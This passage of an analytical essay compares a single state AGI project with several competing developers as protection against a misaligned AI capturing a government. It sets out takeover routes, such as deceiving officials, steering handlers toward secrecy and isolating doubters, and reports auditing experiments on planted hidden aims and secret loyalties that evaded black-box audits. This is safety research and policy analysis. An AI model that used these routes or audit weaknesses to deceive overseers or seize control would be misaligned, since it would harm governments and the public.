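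All of this could happen without government ownership. Kokotajlo describes a company that shares its secret with the president, and the company's staff would face the same pressures as civil servants. A state project would be worse if it put everyone under classification rules from the start and left no competitor whose researchers might reach a different conclusion. But much of his criticism would not apply to a state project that reported to Congress and admitted outside scientists.

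Kokotajlo used to think openness was bad because announcing progress would set off an intense race, which somebody who neglected safety or used AI aggressively would win. He now thinks rivals are already racing about as fast as they can, and that China will learn of an American project whether or not the American public does. He had also treated openness as a choice between publishing a model's weights and telling nobody anything. A developer could instead publish what its systems can do, explain why it thinks they are safe, and let 10,000 outside researchers study them under supervision, without giving terrorists the weights. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to work on safety. Finally, he had assumed it would be enough for good people to build AGI first, but he now expects that even good people would be tempted to abuse so much power.

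The review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites work that supports him on two points. Toby Ord documents how Soviet spies undermined the Manhattan Project's security, and Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can severely damage an organization's ability to deliberate.

A reader of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* objected that American companies spy on one another less effectively than the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so they would learn a good deal from openness and progress faster. This is a fair objection to openness among private companies, but it favours a state project, which would have no domestic competitors and could therefore be more open at home if its officials wanted to be. Another reader pointed out that a misaligned system would have reason to steer its handlers towards secrecy, to keep away the people most likely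 to detect the misalignment.

In a footnote, Kokotajlo gave rough odds for how his secret project would turn out, but the categories do not match the ones he described. He described five kinds of misalignment, numbered 1 to 5, and an unnumbered fully aligned system. His odds cover seven types, numbered 0 to 6, and add up to 95 percent.

| Type | Kokotajlo's description | Odds | Has aims its makers did not intend? |
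|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 35% | Unclear |
| 1 | Some intended aims are missing and others have taken their place | 15% | Yes |
| 2 | The aims are as intended, but a likely change in circumstances would alter them | 15% | Yes, after the change |
| 3 | The aims are a lasting but subtly wrong version of the intended ones | 5% | Yes |
| 4 | The aims are as intended, but have catastrophic effects nobody foresaw | 5% | No |
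| 5 | The aims are as intended, but reflect the makers' vices | 5% | No |
| 6 | None | 15% | Unclear |

If Type 0 is the fully aligned system, the remaining types add up to 60 percent. If Type 6 is, they add up to 80 percent. Either way, Kokotajlo thought failure more likely than success. But systems of Types 4 and 5 have exactly the aims their makers intended, so they are not misaligned in the sense used here. Types 1 to 3 add up to 35 percent. The other undescribed type could raise that to 50 percent if Type 0 is the aligned one, or to 70 percent if Type 6 is. Kokotajlo says it is very difficult to put numbers on these outcomes. He also gives no odds for an open project or for several companies, so his figures cannot show how much of the danger comes from secrecy.

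### What a misaligned system would share with a coup plotter

In their Forethought report on coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar name three things that would make an AI-enabled coup easier: AI workers that obey one leader, secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful AI. In a post introducing the report, Forethought's researchers describe AI takeover as a very similar threat. In both cases people develop superhuman AI and it seizes power, for itself in a takeover or for a small group in a coup.

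Rulers have always needed the cooperation of people who could resist them. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and clerks can leak an illegal order. A leader who replaces them with AI that follows only his instructions no longer has to persuade anybody. A misaligned system would not be loyal to him, but it would still benefit, because the people who might have refused to carry out its plans would be gone. If the whole army answered to one person, the system would need to mislead only that person.

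The argument about secret loyalties applies almost unchanged to misaligned systems. A system that secretly serves a director and one with an accidental aim could both behave well in tests, pass the trait on to later models and wait for an opportunity. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says he expects planted loyalties to become possible earlier. A conspirator could have a million AI researchers work out how to train a model to pass every known test, while a misaligned system would have to work out how to pass them by itself, perhaps at the first attempt. But a conspirator leaves evidence, such as training records and stored copies of old models, and has colleagues who may come forward, whereas an accidental fault involves no conspirators who could confess.

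The concern about exclusive access needs more adjustment to apply to a misaligned system. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that a few executives or officials will have far better AI for strategy, hacking and weapons design than anyone who might oppose them. A misaligned system would already have these abilities and would benefit if everyone else lacked them. Auditors, courts and rival firms with much weaker AI would struggle to check its code or to notice that its advice was slanted.

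Forethought's report points out that nobody outside a single project would understand its methods well enough to audit it, while the project's own audits might rely on AI with the same hidden loyalty as the system being audited. If several projects had similar abilities, their systems could monitor one another in the armed forces. Both points apply to a misaligned system too. But if a state project allowed more time for safety research, as its supporters hope, accidental misalignment could become less likely, while a would-be dictator would be no less ambitious. The case against a single project is therefore stronger when the threat is a human-led coup than when it is capture by a misaligned system.

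### How a coup could end in capture

A plotter might rely on AI that only appears loyal, as the fictional Dr. Reeves does. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says that a president who gave such a system control of a robot army would be laying the groundwork for an AI takeover while believing he was staging his own.

Plotters would also supervise the AI poorly. In an online discussion of Forethought's report, Finnveden argued that they would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and could not easily use people to control it, because most people would oppose the plot. Another participant added that plotters would teach the AI to defeat audits, rush it into the armed forces, and carry out plans they did not fully understand. The same participant suggested that a misaligned system could divide and rule, as the conquistadors did, by helping ambitious officials and gaining influence with each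 favour.

The system might capture the state and still leave the winner in office. Foreign governments would rather negotiate with a president than with an AI, so a leader who wrongly believed he was in charge could be useful to the system for years.

Fear of this outcome could deter some plotters. Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, suggested that a company head who gave an AI a secret loyalty should worry that it also had a secret loyalty of its own. If he was only 95 percent sure that it did not, he would be taking a 1 in 20 chance of hastening an AI takeover, even though his life was already comfortable. Davidson was not convinced, because he expects companies to deploy their systems widely whatever the risk. But he accepted that a plotter would need to push AI into the army faster than other companies did, so anyone who took misalignment seriously would have a reason to hold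 back.

If a state project makes coups more likely, it also makes capture by this route more likely. The total risk of capture could still fall. One participant in the discussion of Forethought's report guessed that a single centralized project would raise the risk of a human takeover but reduce the risk from misalignment.

### Private monopolies, slow ministries and rival agencies

A private company could also build the system that captures a state. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) begins with the idea that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, much as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already use AI to fix the flaws that AI finds. In June 2026 the leading companies were a few months apart, but Cotra thinks that once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a vast difference in ability.

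The police and the armed forces might then depend entirely on one company, because no other AI could defend them against its system. If that system were loyal to the company's chief executive, it would be as if foreign double agents ran the government. The company might instead sell nothing and use its AI to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

Cotra's argument weakens the case against a state project, because the realistic alternative may be one dominant company. She considers keeping several companies level, but this would be difficult to arrange, and a closer race would leave less time for safety work. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop the chief executive from secretly changing this. An outside body would check compliance with both rules.

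The rule about selling internal models would probably help more against capture, since outsiders could examine the strongest systems for unintended faults. It is also the rule officials would be least willing to apply to a classified project.

Cotra describes another danger that competition might not prevent. If the AI systems running the American and Chinese armed forces were both severely misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments even if their goals differed, as happens in the AI 2027 scenario. Systems from three American companies might conceivably do the same. Having several developers would be a safeguard only if their systems would expose one another.

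Another reply is that governments change slowly, which would give people time to notice a problem. A tax office may take years to replace its software, and an army tests equipment before relying on it. Davidson makes a related point about company coups in the AXRP interview. He expects armed forces to use hundreds of AI systems in hundreds of kinds of equipment, overseen by security staff who worry about foreign sabotage. A company might find it too hard to secretly control all of these systems, and so might a misaligned system.

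But capture could begin without weapons. A ministry can start using an AI adviser long before it rebuilds its computer systems, and an adviser that drafts every minister's briefings already influences budgets and appointments. Even for a coup, Davidson thinks control of 10 percent of the military's AI could be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing in the confusion. A state project might also speed up adoption, because its director could ask the president to order ministries to use its systems.

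States also have agencies that distrust one another, so if an intelligence agency's figures looked wrong, the army's analysts or a legislative committee might say so. This protects the state only while the agencies can reach independent conclusions. Forethought's report describes a scenario in which most army officers consult the same AI adviser because it is better than the others. Plotters hack it and make it tell every officer at once that the rest of the army supports their coup. A misaligned adviser could tell officers the same lie without being hacked. If a state project supplied every agency's AI, the agencies would still be rivals but would all get their advice from one source. The government could keep human analysts in each agency or buy some AI from smaller firms, though those firms' systems would probably be weaker.

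Slow ministries and rival agencies make sudden capture look unlikely. They offer less protection against gradual capture, in which each ministry adopts the system for its own good reasons and no rival sees a particular moment to object.

### Taking the state back

Suppose a misaligned system already controls the budget, the intelligence reports and much of the army's planning. To reverse the capture, people would have to notice it, agree that it had happened, have the means to act, and then rebuild the institutions the system had been running.

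Capture would be hard to notice because a captured government could still perform well. Pistillo and colleagues warn that once AI agents set research priorities, the staff of an AI company may lose sight of which goals the agents are pursuing and why. The same could happen in a ministry. An official might see that spending on data centres had risen every year under four ministers with different policies, and the system would have a plausible explanation for each rise. If another developer had AI of similar ability, she could use it to analyse the same accounts and compare the explanations. In a country with one project, she would have to rely on human auditors, foreign allies or older models.

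Even if many officials became suspicious, each might think she was the only one. Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which Davidson discusses in the AXRP interview, explains military coups in a similar way. Soldiers want to avoid bloodshed and to be on the winning side, so a small group can win by convincing them that everyone else has already accepted the new leaders, which is why plotters seize radio stations. A system that summarized officials' messages and briefed their superiors could be more effective than a radio station, because it could keep doubters from learning about each other.

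Expectations might also shift quickly against the system if a few respected people showed publicly that it had lied. An independent laboratory could supply the proof, but if it was a competitor, officials might dismiss its accusation as a sales tactic. Laboratories might also disagree about what was wrong with the system.

A state project's AI would be easier to switch off. The project's computers might all be in one region, as Harris and Harris expect, with one list of people who can access the weights and one authority that can cut the power. With three companies, officials would have to identify the affected systems, get into many more data centres, and deal with copies run by customers. Soldiers could shut down a state project in an afternoon if the system had not yet copied itself elsewhere or taken control of the site's defences.

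Shutting the system down would also stop everything it ran. If one system paid pensions, scheduled fuel deliveries and ran the air defences, a president who cut the power might do more harm in a week than the system had done in a year. The president would be inclined to wait for firmer evidence, and the country would grow more dependent on the system in the meantime. So although a state project is physically easier to shut down, its government would find the decision harder.

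After a shutdown, people would have to do the work themselves or find AI they could trust. In the AXRP interview, Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana after which the soldiers eventually handed power back, because dissatisfaction was widespread and the country could not function well without the rest of society. Sufficiently powerful AI could remove that leverage, since a strike achieves little when machines can do the strikers' jobs. It could also slow recovery, because the officials who knew how to draw up a budget would have retired and their successors would never have learned. This could happen whether the AI came from a company or from the state.

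The number of developers matters more for finding sound AI. If a fault had passed from one generation of models to the next inside the only project, engineers would have to go back to a model from before the fault, provided someone had kept it and could identify it. A separate company might have a sound, current model and researchers who understood it. But if three companies had trained their models on the same faulty data, they might all have to start again.

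An easy shutdown would help most in the first months of a capture, when ministries could still manage without the system. The longer the capture lasted, the more the country would need an independent developer and people who remembered how to do the work the system had taken over. A single state project therefore seems to make a capture harder to reverse, unless people notice it early. A government could reduce this disadvantage by keeping enough trained staff to run essential services for a few months after switching off its only AI.

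## The probability models: one project compared with several

Three developers are more likely than one to produce a misaligned AI system, but they are also more likely to produce a sound one that could expose or resist it. In a simple probability model, which effect matters more depends mainly on whether one misaligned system could capture the state even with sound systems of similar ability around it.

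### A worked comparison

Suppose each project has a probability *p* of unknowingly deploying a misaligned system. Let *u* be the probability that such a system captures the state if the country has no sound AI system, and *s* the probability if it has at least one. The numbers below are illustrative because nobody knows the real ones.

If *p* = 0.2, a single project has a 20% chance of producing a misaligned system. If it does, the country has no sound AI to fall back on. The probability of capture is therefore 0.2*u*.

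Now take three projects with the same *p* whose failures are independent. All three fail with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. All three succeed with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, so at least one fails with probability 0.488. In the remaining 0.488 − 0.008 = 0.48, the country has a mixture of misaligned and sound systems. The probability of capture is 0.008*u* + 0.48*s*, and three projects are safer than one if

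0.008*u* + 0.48*s* < 0.2*u*, which means *s*/*u* < (0.2 − 0.008) / 0.48 = 0.40.

For three projects to be at least as safe as one, sound rivals would have to prevent at least 60 percent of the captures that would otherwise succeed. Suppose a misaligned system with no sound rival captures the state half the time (*u* = 0.5). If sound rivals cut that to one time in ten, three projects give a 5.2 percent chance of capture, against 10 percent for one project. If they cut it only to three times in ten, three projects give 14.8 percent, and the single project is safer.

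For three independent projects, the break-even simplifies to (1 + *p*)/3, which is 0.34 if *p* is 0.01 and 0.50 if *p* is 0.5, so it doesn't depend much on how hard alignment is. When failures are rare, three projects produce a misaligned system about three times as often as one project does. They are therefore safer only if each misaligned system is less than about a third as dangerous as one from a single project would be.

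The failures might also have a common cause, such as faulty training data. Suppose this cause makes all three projects fail with probability 0.1, and each project also has a separate risk of 0.111. Each project's total risk is still 0.2, but all three now fail with probability 0.101 and at least one fails with probability 0.368. The break-even hardly changes, to 0.37, but the possible benefit shrinks a great deal. If sound systems could always stop a misaligned one, three independent projects would reduce the chance of capture from 0.2*u* to 0.008*u*, whereas three projects with this shared risk would only roughly halve it. Measurements of how often different developers' models fail together are therefore important for estimating how much several projects could help.

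Competition might also make each project more careless. If racing raises *p* to 0.3 for three independent projects, while a lone project stays at 0.2, the break-even falls to 0.27. If the three projects also share half of that risk, the break-even falls to 0.12, and sound systems would have to prevent 88 percent of captures.

| Three projects | Risk for each | All three fail | At least one fails | Safer than one project at 0.2 if *s*/*u* is below |
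|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.488 | 0.40 |
| Half the risk shared | 0.2 | 0.101 | 0.368 | 0.37 |
| Independent, racing | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.657 | 0.27 |
| Half the risk shared, racing | 0.3 | 0.155 | 0.525 | 0.12 |

The same model can also cover whether people reverse a capture. In the earlier comparison with three independent projects, where *u* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.3, a single project gave the lower chance of capture. If people fail to reverse 80 percent of captures when they have no sound AI, but only 40 percent when they have some, the chance of a lasting capture is 8 percent with one project and 6.1 percent with three. A state project could therefore reduce the chance of capture while increasing the chance of a lasting one.

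Among other simplifications, the model treats two misaligned systems and one sound one as no worse than one misaligned system and two sound ones. It also assumes that somebody can use the sound system. If its owner keeps it secret, or officials ignore what it finds, *s* will be close to *u*.

### Whether one misaligned system is enough

A reader who replied to Forethought's note on centralizing Western AGI development argued that one misaligned system would probably be enough to do serious harm. The reader compared building an AGI to drawing from an urn of aligned and misaligned systems. More projects mean more draws, even if nobody is racing, and one misaligned system could do more harm than several aligned ones could undo.

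The argument depends on attack being easier than defence. People die easily, terrorists often succeed, and an AI system might gain control by threatening a few people and their families. The reader thought that if one lab built an aligned system and another built a misaligned one three months later, the head start would help very little. The reader wanted one careful process that inspected every system, used the aligned ones for alignment research, and built another only when a misaligned one had become very unlikely.

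Aaron Scher makes a related argument in an online comment about surviving a misaligned superintelligence. He expects superintelligent AI to compress about a century of technological progress into five years, producing many lethal technologies. He thinks aligned systems would fail to defend the world against at least one of them.

These arguments are stronger for extinction than for the capture of a state. A system has to succeed only once to release a pathogen, but to control a country's budget and army for years it has to keep deceiving officials, and a sound model that can audit the same accounts has a new chance to catch it every month. Threats or a sudden seizure of automated weapons might work in both cases. But for gradual capture, *s* could be well below *u*.

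One of Forethought's researchers answered that a single responsible lab might make the others safer. It could find an alignment method and share it, or produce convincing experiments showing that ordinary training leads AI to seek power. Other labs would then have no excuse for ignoring the problem. The researcher expected better odds with five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than with one project that had a two-in-five chance of solving it.

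With one project, the chance of capture would be 0.6*u*, and with five projects, two of them sound, it would be *s*. So the researcher was predicting that *s* is less than 0.6*u*. That would not be enough to favour three projects if *p* is 0.2, because *s* would then have to be below 0.4*u*.

The reader who proposed the urn estimated that if some lab found an alignment method, sharing it would have a 75 percent chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe. The reader gave convincing experiments 30 percent and better safety practices 20 percent. But sharing a method could mean giving valuable secrets to competitors, and the reader had seen little sign that companies would do it. Forethought's researcher accepted that the balance might reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. That is quite a large concession, since people fear a state project would build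 roughly that kind of AI.

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, is much more optimistic about having many systems. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he argues that wide access to AI helps defenders secure their own computers, and he wants developers to check their AI systems with ones built by other developers. He also thinks several competing labs are far less risky than one, even if none of them releases its model weights. Asked what would change his mind, he named evidence that an AI model could pose a material risk of extinction by itself. So he and the reader with the urn disagree about the facts. If one model can do that much damage while others are trying to stop it, Naam's preference for many models loses most of its support.

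Naam's *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (July 2026) puts the burden of proof on people who want a single system. He wrote that the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments, while more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power. Because that history is about human rulers, it is strong evidence against giving a director like the fictional Dr. Reeves the only AGI, but weaker evidence on whether three AI systems would catch a fault in one of them. A reader of the essay pointed out that nobody would feel safer in a world with a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

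The private companies in the realistic alternative are also far from the arrangement Naam wants, because a lab can't check a rival's strongest model while the rival keeps it in-house.

### How competition at home could raise the risk

The increase from 0.2 to 0.3 in the worked comparison is arbitrary, but a formal model gives a reason to expect some increase. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI succeeds with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

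A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anybody is, itself included. Suppose every team has chosen safety level *z*, and one of them considers cutting its own level by a tiny amount *ε*:

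- The cut raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *ze* more to the team than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is *εze*/*μ*.
- The team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly more likely to end in disaster. The expected cost is *ε*/*n*.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *z* = *μ*/(*en*). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the risk is 50 percent for two teams, 67 percent for three and 80 percent for five.

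In this model, the teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. This is in tension with Kokotajlo's case for openness, though he mostly wants developers to publish evidence about safety as well as what their systems can do.

More teams mean more danger, with one exception. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Extra teams can therefore reduce the risk when capability matters much more than cutting corners. For example, with *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the formula gives 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five, while with *μ* = 1 it gives 56 percent for two and 72 percent for five. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge is the most helpful way to change the number of teams,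 and that splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations.

The assumptions in Armstrong and colleagues' model almost guarantee that it favors a state project. A single team has no rival to beat, so it would choose complete safety and never cause a disaster. The first AI also decides everything, so no sound system can arrive later and help. In the terms of the worked comparison, they assume that a lone project has a *p* of zero and that *s* equals *u*. Their result is good evidence that competition can make developers careless, but it can't show how often a careful monopoly would make an honest mistake, or what a second developer could do about it.

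Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought expect one project to reduce racing among Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside a state project could still compete with each other. Private competitors also have some reasons to be careful, because they can attract customers with safer systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and look for faults in each other's models. Hadshar and Davidson also think the government could regulate the worst racing without merging the companies.

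The reader who used the urn analogy had seen no such competition over safety in the year before the note appeared, and argued that regulation strict enough to work would amount to centralization anyway. Forethought's researcher replied that they used "centralization" only to mean one project training the basic models. The distinction matters because an official body that had to approve every large training run at three companies could limit the number of draws from the urn and still leave the country with more than one AI system.

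### The race with China

Merging the American labs would not stop a Chinese lab from drawing from the urn. It could also change how fast both countries develop AI, though Hadshar and Davidson could not tell whether it would speed them up or slow them down.

A single American project could combine all the country's AI chips and get further ahead of China. That lead might let it slow down later, because a government two years ahead could pause for six months and stay ahead, while one only three months ahead could not. But China might centralize too, perhaps more efficiently, or try to slow the American project down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. Bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas could also shrink the lead. And if officials had created the project to beat China, they would find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment,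 even if they had time to do so.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for racing undermines itself. People who want to race assume that the first country with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. An AI that provided this advantage could defeat a great power's armed forces, so losing control of it would be catastrophic for the country that built it. It would also have to improve extremely fast, or a rival could catch up or interfere. That speed would leave researchers little time to develop new methods of control, and methods that worked on a weaker system may stop working.

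Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they show how a government could accept a large risk of it. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. A state project set up by such leaders could have a *p* well above zero even if its engineers were careful.

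Katzke and Futerman still think both countries could hold back, because each would prefer mutual restraint to a race. They call this a trust dilemma and illustrate it with payoffs of 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, their argument requires that it get 2 and the other get 0, although their table, read in the usual order, reverses these. With those numbers, a country does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. The threshold is low because they value mutual restraint very highly, and a government less afraid of losing control would need much more trust to hold back.

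*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers for a country that races: its rival might win, the race might start a war, or both countries might lose control of the AI. A race would leave less time for alignment research and take money and people away from it. It would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for China and the United States to cooperate on safety. If governments disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one may decide what happens to everybody.

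Regulation can sometimes restrain a race to the bottom within one country, but this is much harder between countries. That weakens the case for a state project, which would remove domestic competition and might intensify international competition.

Based on China's public statements and actions, Rendall and colleagues also doubt that it is racing to superintelligence. They warn that it might start if it comes to believe that the United States is racing. An openly announced American project modelled on the Manhattan Project would be fairly strong evidence of that. Three private companies that promise to beat China also give it cause for alarm, so a state project would increase a danger that already exists.

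In the worked comparison, if pressure from China raised a state project's *p* to 0.3 while three independent companies stayed at 0.2, the break-even would rise from 0.40 to 0.61. Three companies would then be safer even if sound systems prevented only 40 percent of captures. It is hard to say whether this case is more realistic than the earlier one, in which racing raised the companies' risk but not the state project's.

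### Whether one project is harder to steal from

Hadshar and Davidson think that, other things being equal, a thief would find it harder to steal model weights from a single project than from several. There would be fewer security systems that could fail, and the project could spend more on each of them and call on the government's best protection. A spy who wants a copy of leading American AI can currently choose the company with the weakest security.

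One reader used invented numbers to illustrate how having several projects could increase the risk of theft. A spy might have a 50 percent chance of breaking into a central project. If the same effort spread over three companies gave a 33 percent chance at each, the chance of breaking into at least one would be about 70 percent. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that all three companies have models worth stealing.

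Other things might not be equal, because a state project would be a more attractive target. China would take it as a sign that the United States considered AGI decisive, and might attack with more resources and earlier, before the project's defences were finished. The project might also be bigger than the companies put together, with more buildings to guard and more employees who could be bribed. The government could instead require strong security at several companies, which would have a strong financial reason to comply if they could not operate without it. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralizing would probably do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China.

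Good security could create another danger. Katzke and Futerman argue that China can keep pace if spies can steal the technology, but that if they can't, China may decide an attack is its only remaining option. The strictest security measures would concentrate the project in a few places, leaving it more exposed to a single military strike.

Theft of the model matters less for capture than for the race between countries, because a stolen copy running in Beijing doesn't put a misaligned system in control of the US government. The theft could shorten the American lead and leave less time for testing, and the thief might also tamper with the original. But even perfect protection against outsiders would not reveal a fault that the project's own researchers had accidentally trained into the model.

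### Why Forethought leans against one project

Hadshar and Davidson say that centralization could raise or lower the risk of AI takeover, depending on whether it worsens the race with China and how bad racing among Western companies would otherwise be. Their best guess is that centralization would not reduce takeover risk significantly, because China would speed up and regulation could make the private alternative tolerable.

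Hadshar and Davidson object to a single project because it would concentrate power. Competing companies have to sell their best systems to stay in business, which gives the rest of society access to powerful AI. A monopoly could keep its best systems to itself, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise and the incentive to expose abuses. The government could require the monopoly to sell access and limit what it could do, but such policies would be easier to remove than competitive pressure. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that would clearly stop a project from ignoring its restrictions once it became powerful enough.

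Forethought's note allows for exceptions even on power. A footnote describes a world in which several American companies get so far ahead that the United States dominates everyone else. In that world, power would be less concentrated if a slower state project let China keep up. The note adds that fierce competition could give a chief executive an excuse to skip the checks that would catch a secret loyalty.

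They listed several ways their guess could be wrong. Perhaps only a single project could be secure enough, regulation would fail to restrain private racing, or China would lack the chips to respond to an American project. Most importantly here, the danger from misaligned AI might outweigh the danger from concentrated power. They doubted this, partly because they put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 percent, but they had not modelled the trade-off. One reader objected that people can abuse concentrated power only if they, and not the AI, still hold it.

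So their conclusion doesn't automatically apply to capture by an AI system. Someone who accepts everything they say about dictators could still prefer one project as protection against misalignment, if *s* is close to *u* and the project would not rush. Their argument about power is relevant to reversal, because the outside experts who could expose a corrupt director are often the ones who could help a country recover from a misaligned system.

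Hadshar and Davidson note that a well-run state project and well-regulated companies are probably correlated, because both need a competent government. This complicates comparing a good version of one with a bad version of the other. In the worked comparison, a government able to keep a state project's *p* at 0.2 might also stop racing from pushing the companies' *p* up to 0.3.

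## The experiments: hidden aims and shared failures in AI models

A second developer protects a state only if its systems lack the first developer's faults and somebody can recognise a fault. Researchers can study both conditions in existing AI models. They test detection by planting an aim in a model and seeing whether inspectors find it. They study shared failure by comparing the mistakes of separately built systems, or by training one model on another's output and looking for traits that carry over.

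### Looking for a planted aim

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until a particular cue appeared in their input. According to a survey, *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behaviour survived standard safety training, and training meant to remove it sometimes taught the models to hide it better. Hubinger's team knew what they had planted, so the experiment did not show whether inspectors without that knowledge could find it.

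In 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues turned that question into a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how developers score answers, and to hide this aim. Four teams with different kinds of access then investigated the model without knowing what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the aim. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) adds that asking the model never worked under realistic conditions, whereas tools that read its internal activity could recover the aim. One such tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks the numbers inside a running model into features that people can interpret, such as one that becomes active when the text is about regulation.

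Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but four teams are a very small sample. The result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 30 to 95 percent. The same people also can't play the game again, because they now know the answer.

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a similar game comparing ten ways of detecting models that deliberately do badly on tests. Sheshadri and colleagues note that inspectors in that game could not identify the underperforming models with only black-box access, meaning they could only send the models text and read the replies.

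To repeat such audits many times, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models and replaced the human inspectors with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Each of the 56 had one of 14 planted behaviours, ranging from constant flattery to a secret loyalty to Russia, whose interests the model subtly favoured when discussing policy. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. Haiku investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, made ten guesses each time, and succeeded if any guess was right.

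The inspector succeeded in 35.5 percent of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58 percent by using another AI model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue. Tools that read or altered the models' internal activity helped less on average but sometimes made a large difference. Some of the models gave sceptical answers about AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. In one of these models, the inspector found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts through conversation and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, one of the tools for reading internal activity.

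Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The average success rate was 51.3 percent on the easiest type of model and 22.2 percent on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. An inspector who had practised only on the easiest type would badly overestimate how well she would do on harder ones.

Access also helped little when the inspector used it poorly. In two thirds of the runs that offered one of the simpler tools, Haiku never tried it. Another tool, meant to make the models more honest, led many of them to admit to faults they did not have. The inspector followed up on these false admissions, and its success rate fell to 22.3 percent.

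These figures could overstate how well real audits would work, because the inspector knew that each model had exactly one planted behaviour and had ten guesses at it. Sheshadri and colleagues add that a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that emerges gradually during training. The figures could also understate how well audits would work, since Haiku 4.5 was much weaker than the best models of December 2026, which might use the same tools better.

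The results weaken one argument for having several companies. A rival firm or journalist examining a released model can usually only talk to it, and conversation was among the less effective methods. A state project could give its inspectors much more access, or none at all.

### Audits of planted loyalties

Lamerton and Roger planted a loyalty to one politician in three sizes of Qwen 2.5, a freely available model. In narrow circumstances, the altered models encouraged users to take extreme and harmful action on the politician's behalf. Otherwise, they behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations where it was meant to, and in at most one in 40 similar conversations where it was not.

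The auditors had only black-box access, and the researchers varied how much the auditors knew. Auditors who knew that a model might have a secret loyalty never exposed it with any of five standard techniques, even when they also knew what circumstances triggered it. The tests covered 150 answers for each model at each level of knowledge. An automated auditor that held longer conversations did no better.

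Once the auditors knew the politician's name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10 to 17 percent of answers, depending on the size of the model. When the automated auditor knew both the name and the circumstances, it brought out the behaviour in 40 to 50 percent of audits. But the smallest model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of audits before anyone had planted a loyalty in it. An auditor with a specific suspicion can therefore wrongly accuse a sound model, which matters if officials will shut down a national system based on an audit.

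Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate how worrying samples of the data were. It picked out planted examples even when they made up only about 3 percent of the data, although it raised more false alarms as they became rarer. The monitor only had to recognise a strange conversation, whereas the auditors had to guess which politician to mention out of everyone a model might serve.

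This is good evidence that inspectors should see the training data, but it is stronger evidence about coups than about capture by a misaligned system. A director like the fictional Dr. Reeves has to put the loyalty into the model somehow, so inspectors may find something incriminating. An accidental aim may leave no such trace. The coin-collecting agent learned to run to the wrong place even though every example in its training data was reasonable.

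In all of these experiments, the experimenters knew the right answer and the target was a fairly modest model. Nobody has tested inspectors on a system more capable than themselves, which is the case that worries people most about AGI. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Programs that fail together

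Long before language models existed, software engineers asked whether separate systems fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail on only about three inputs in a million.

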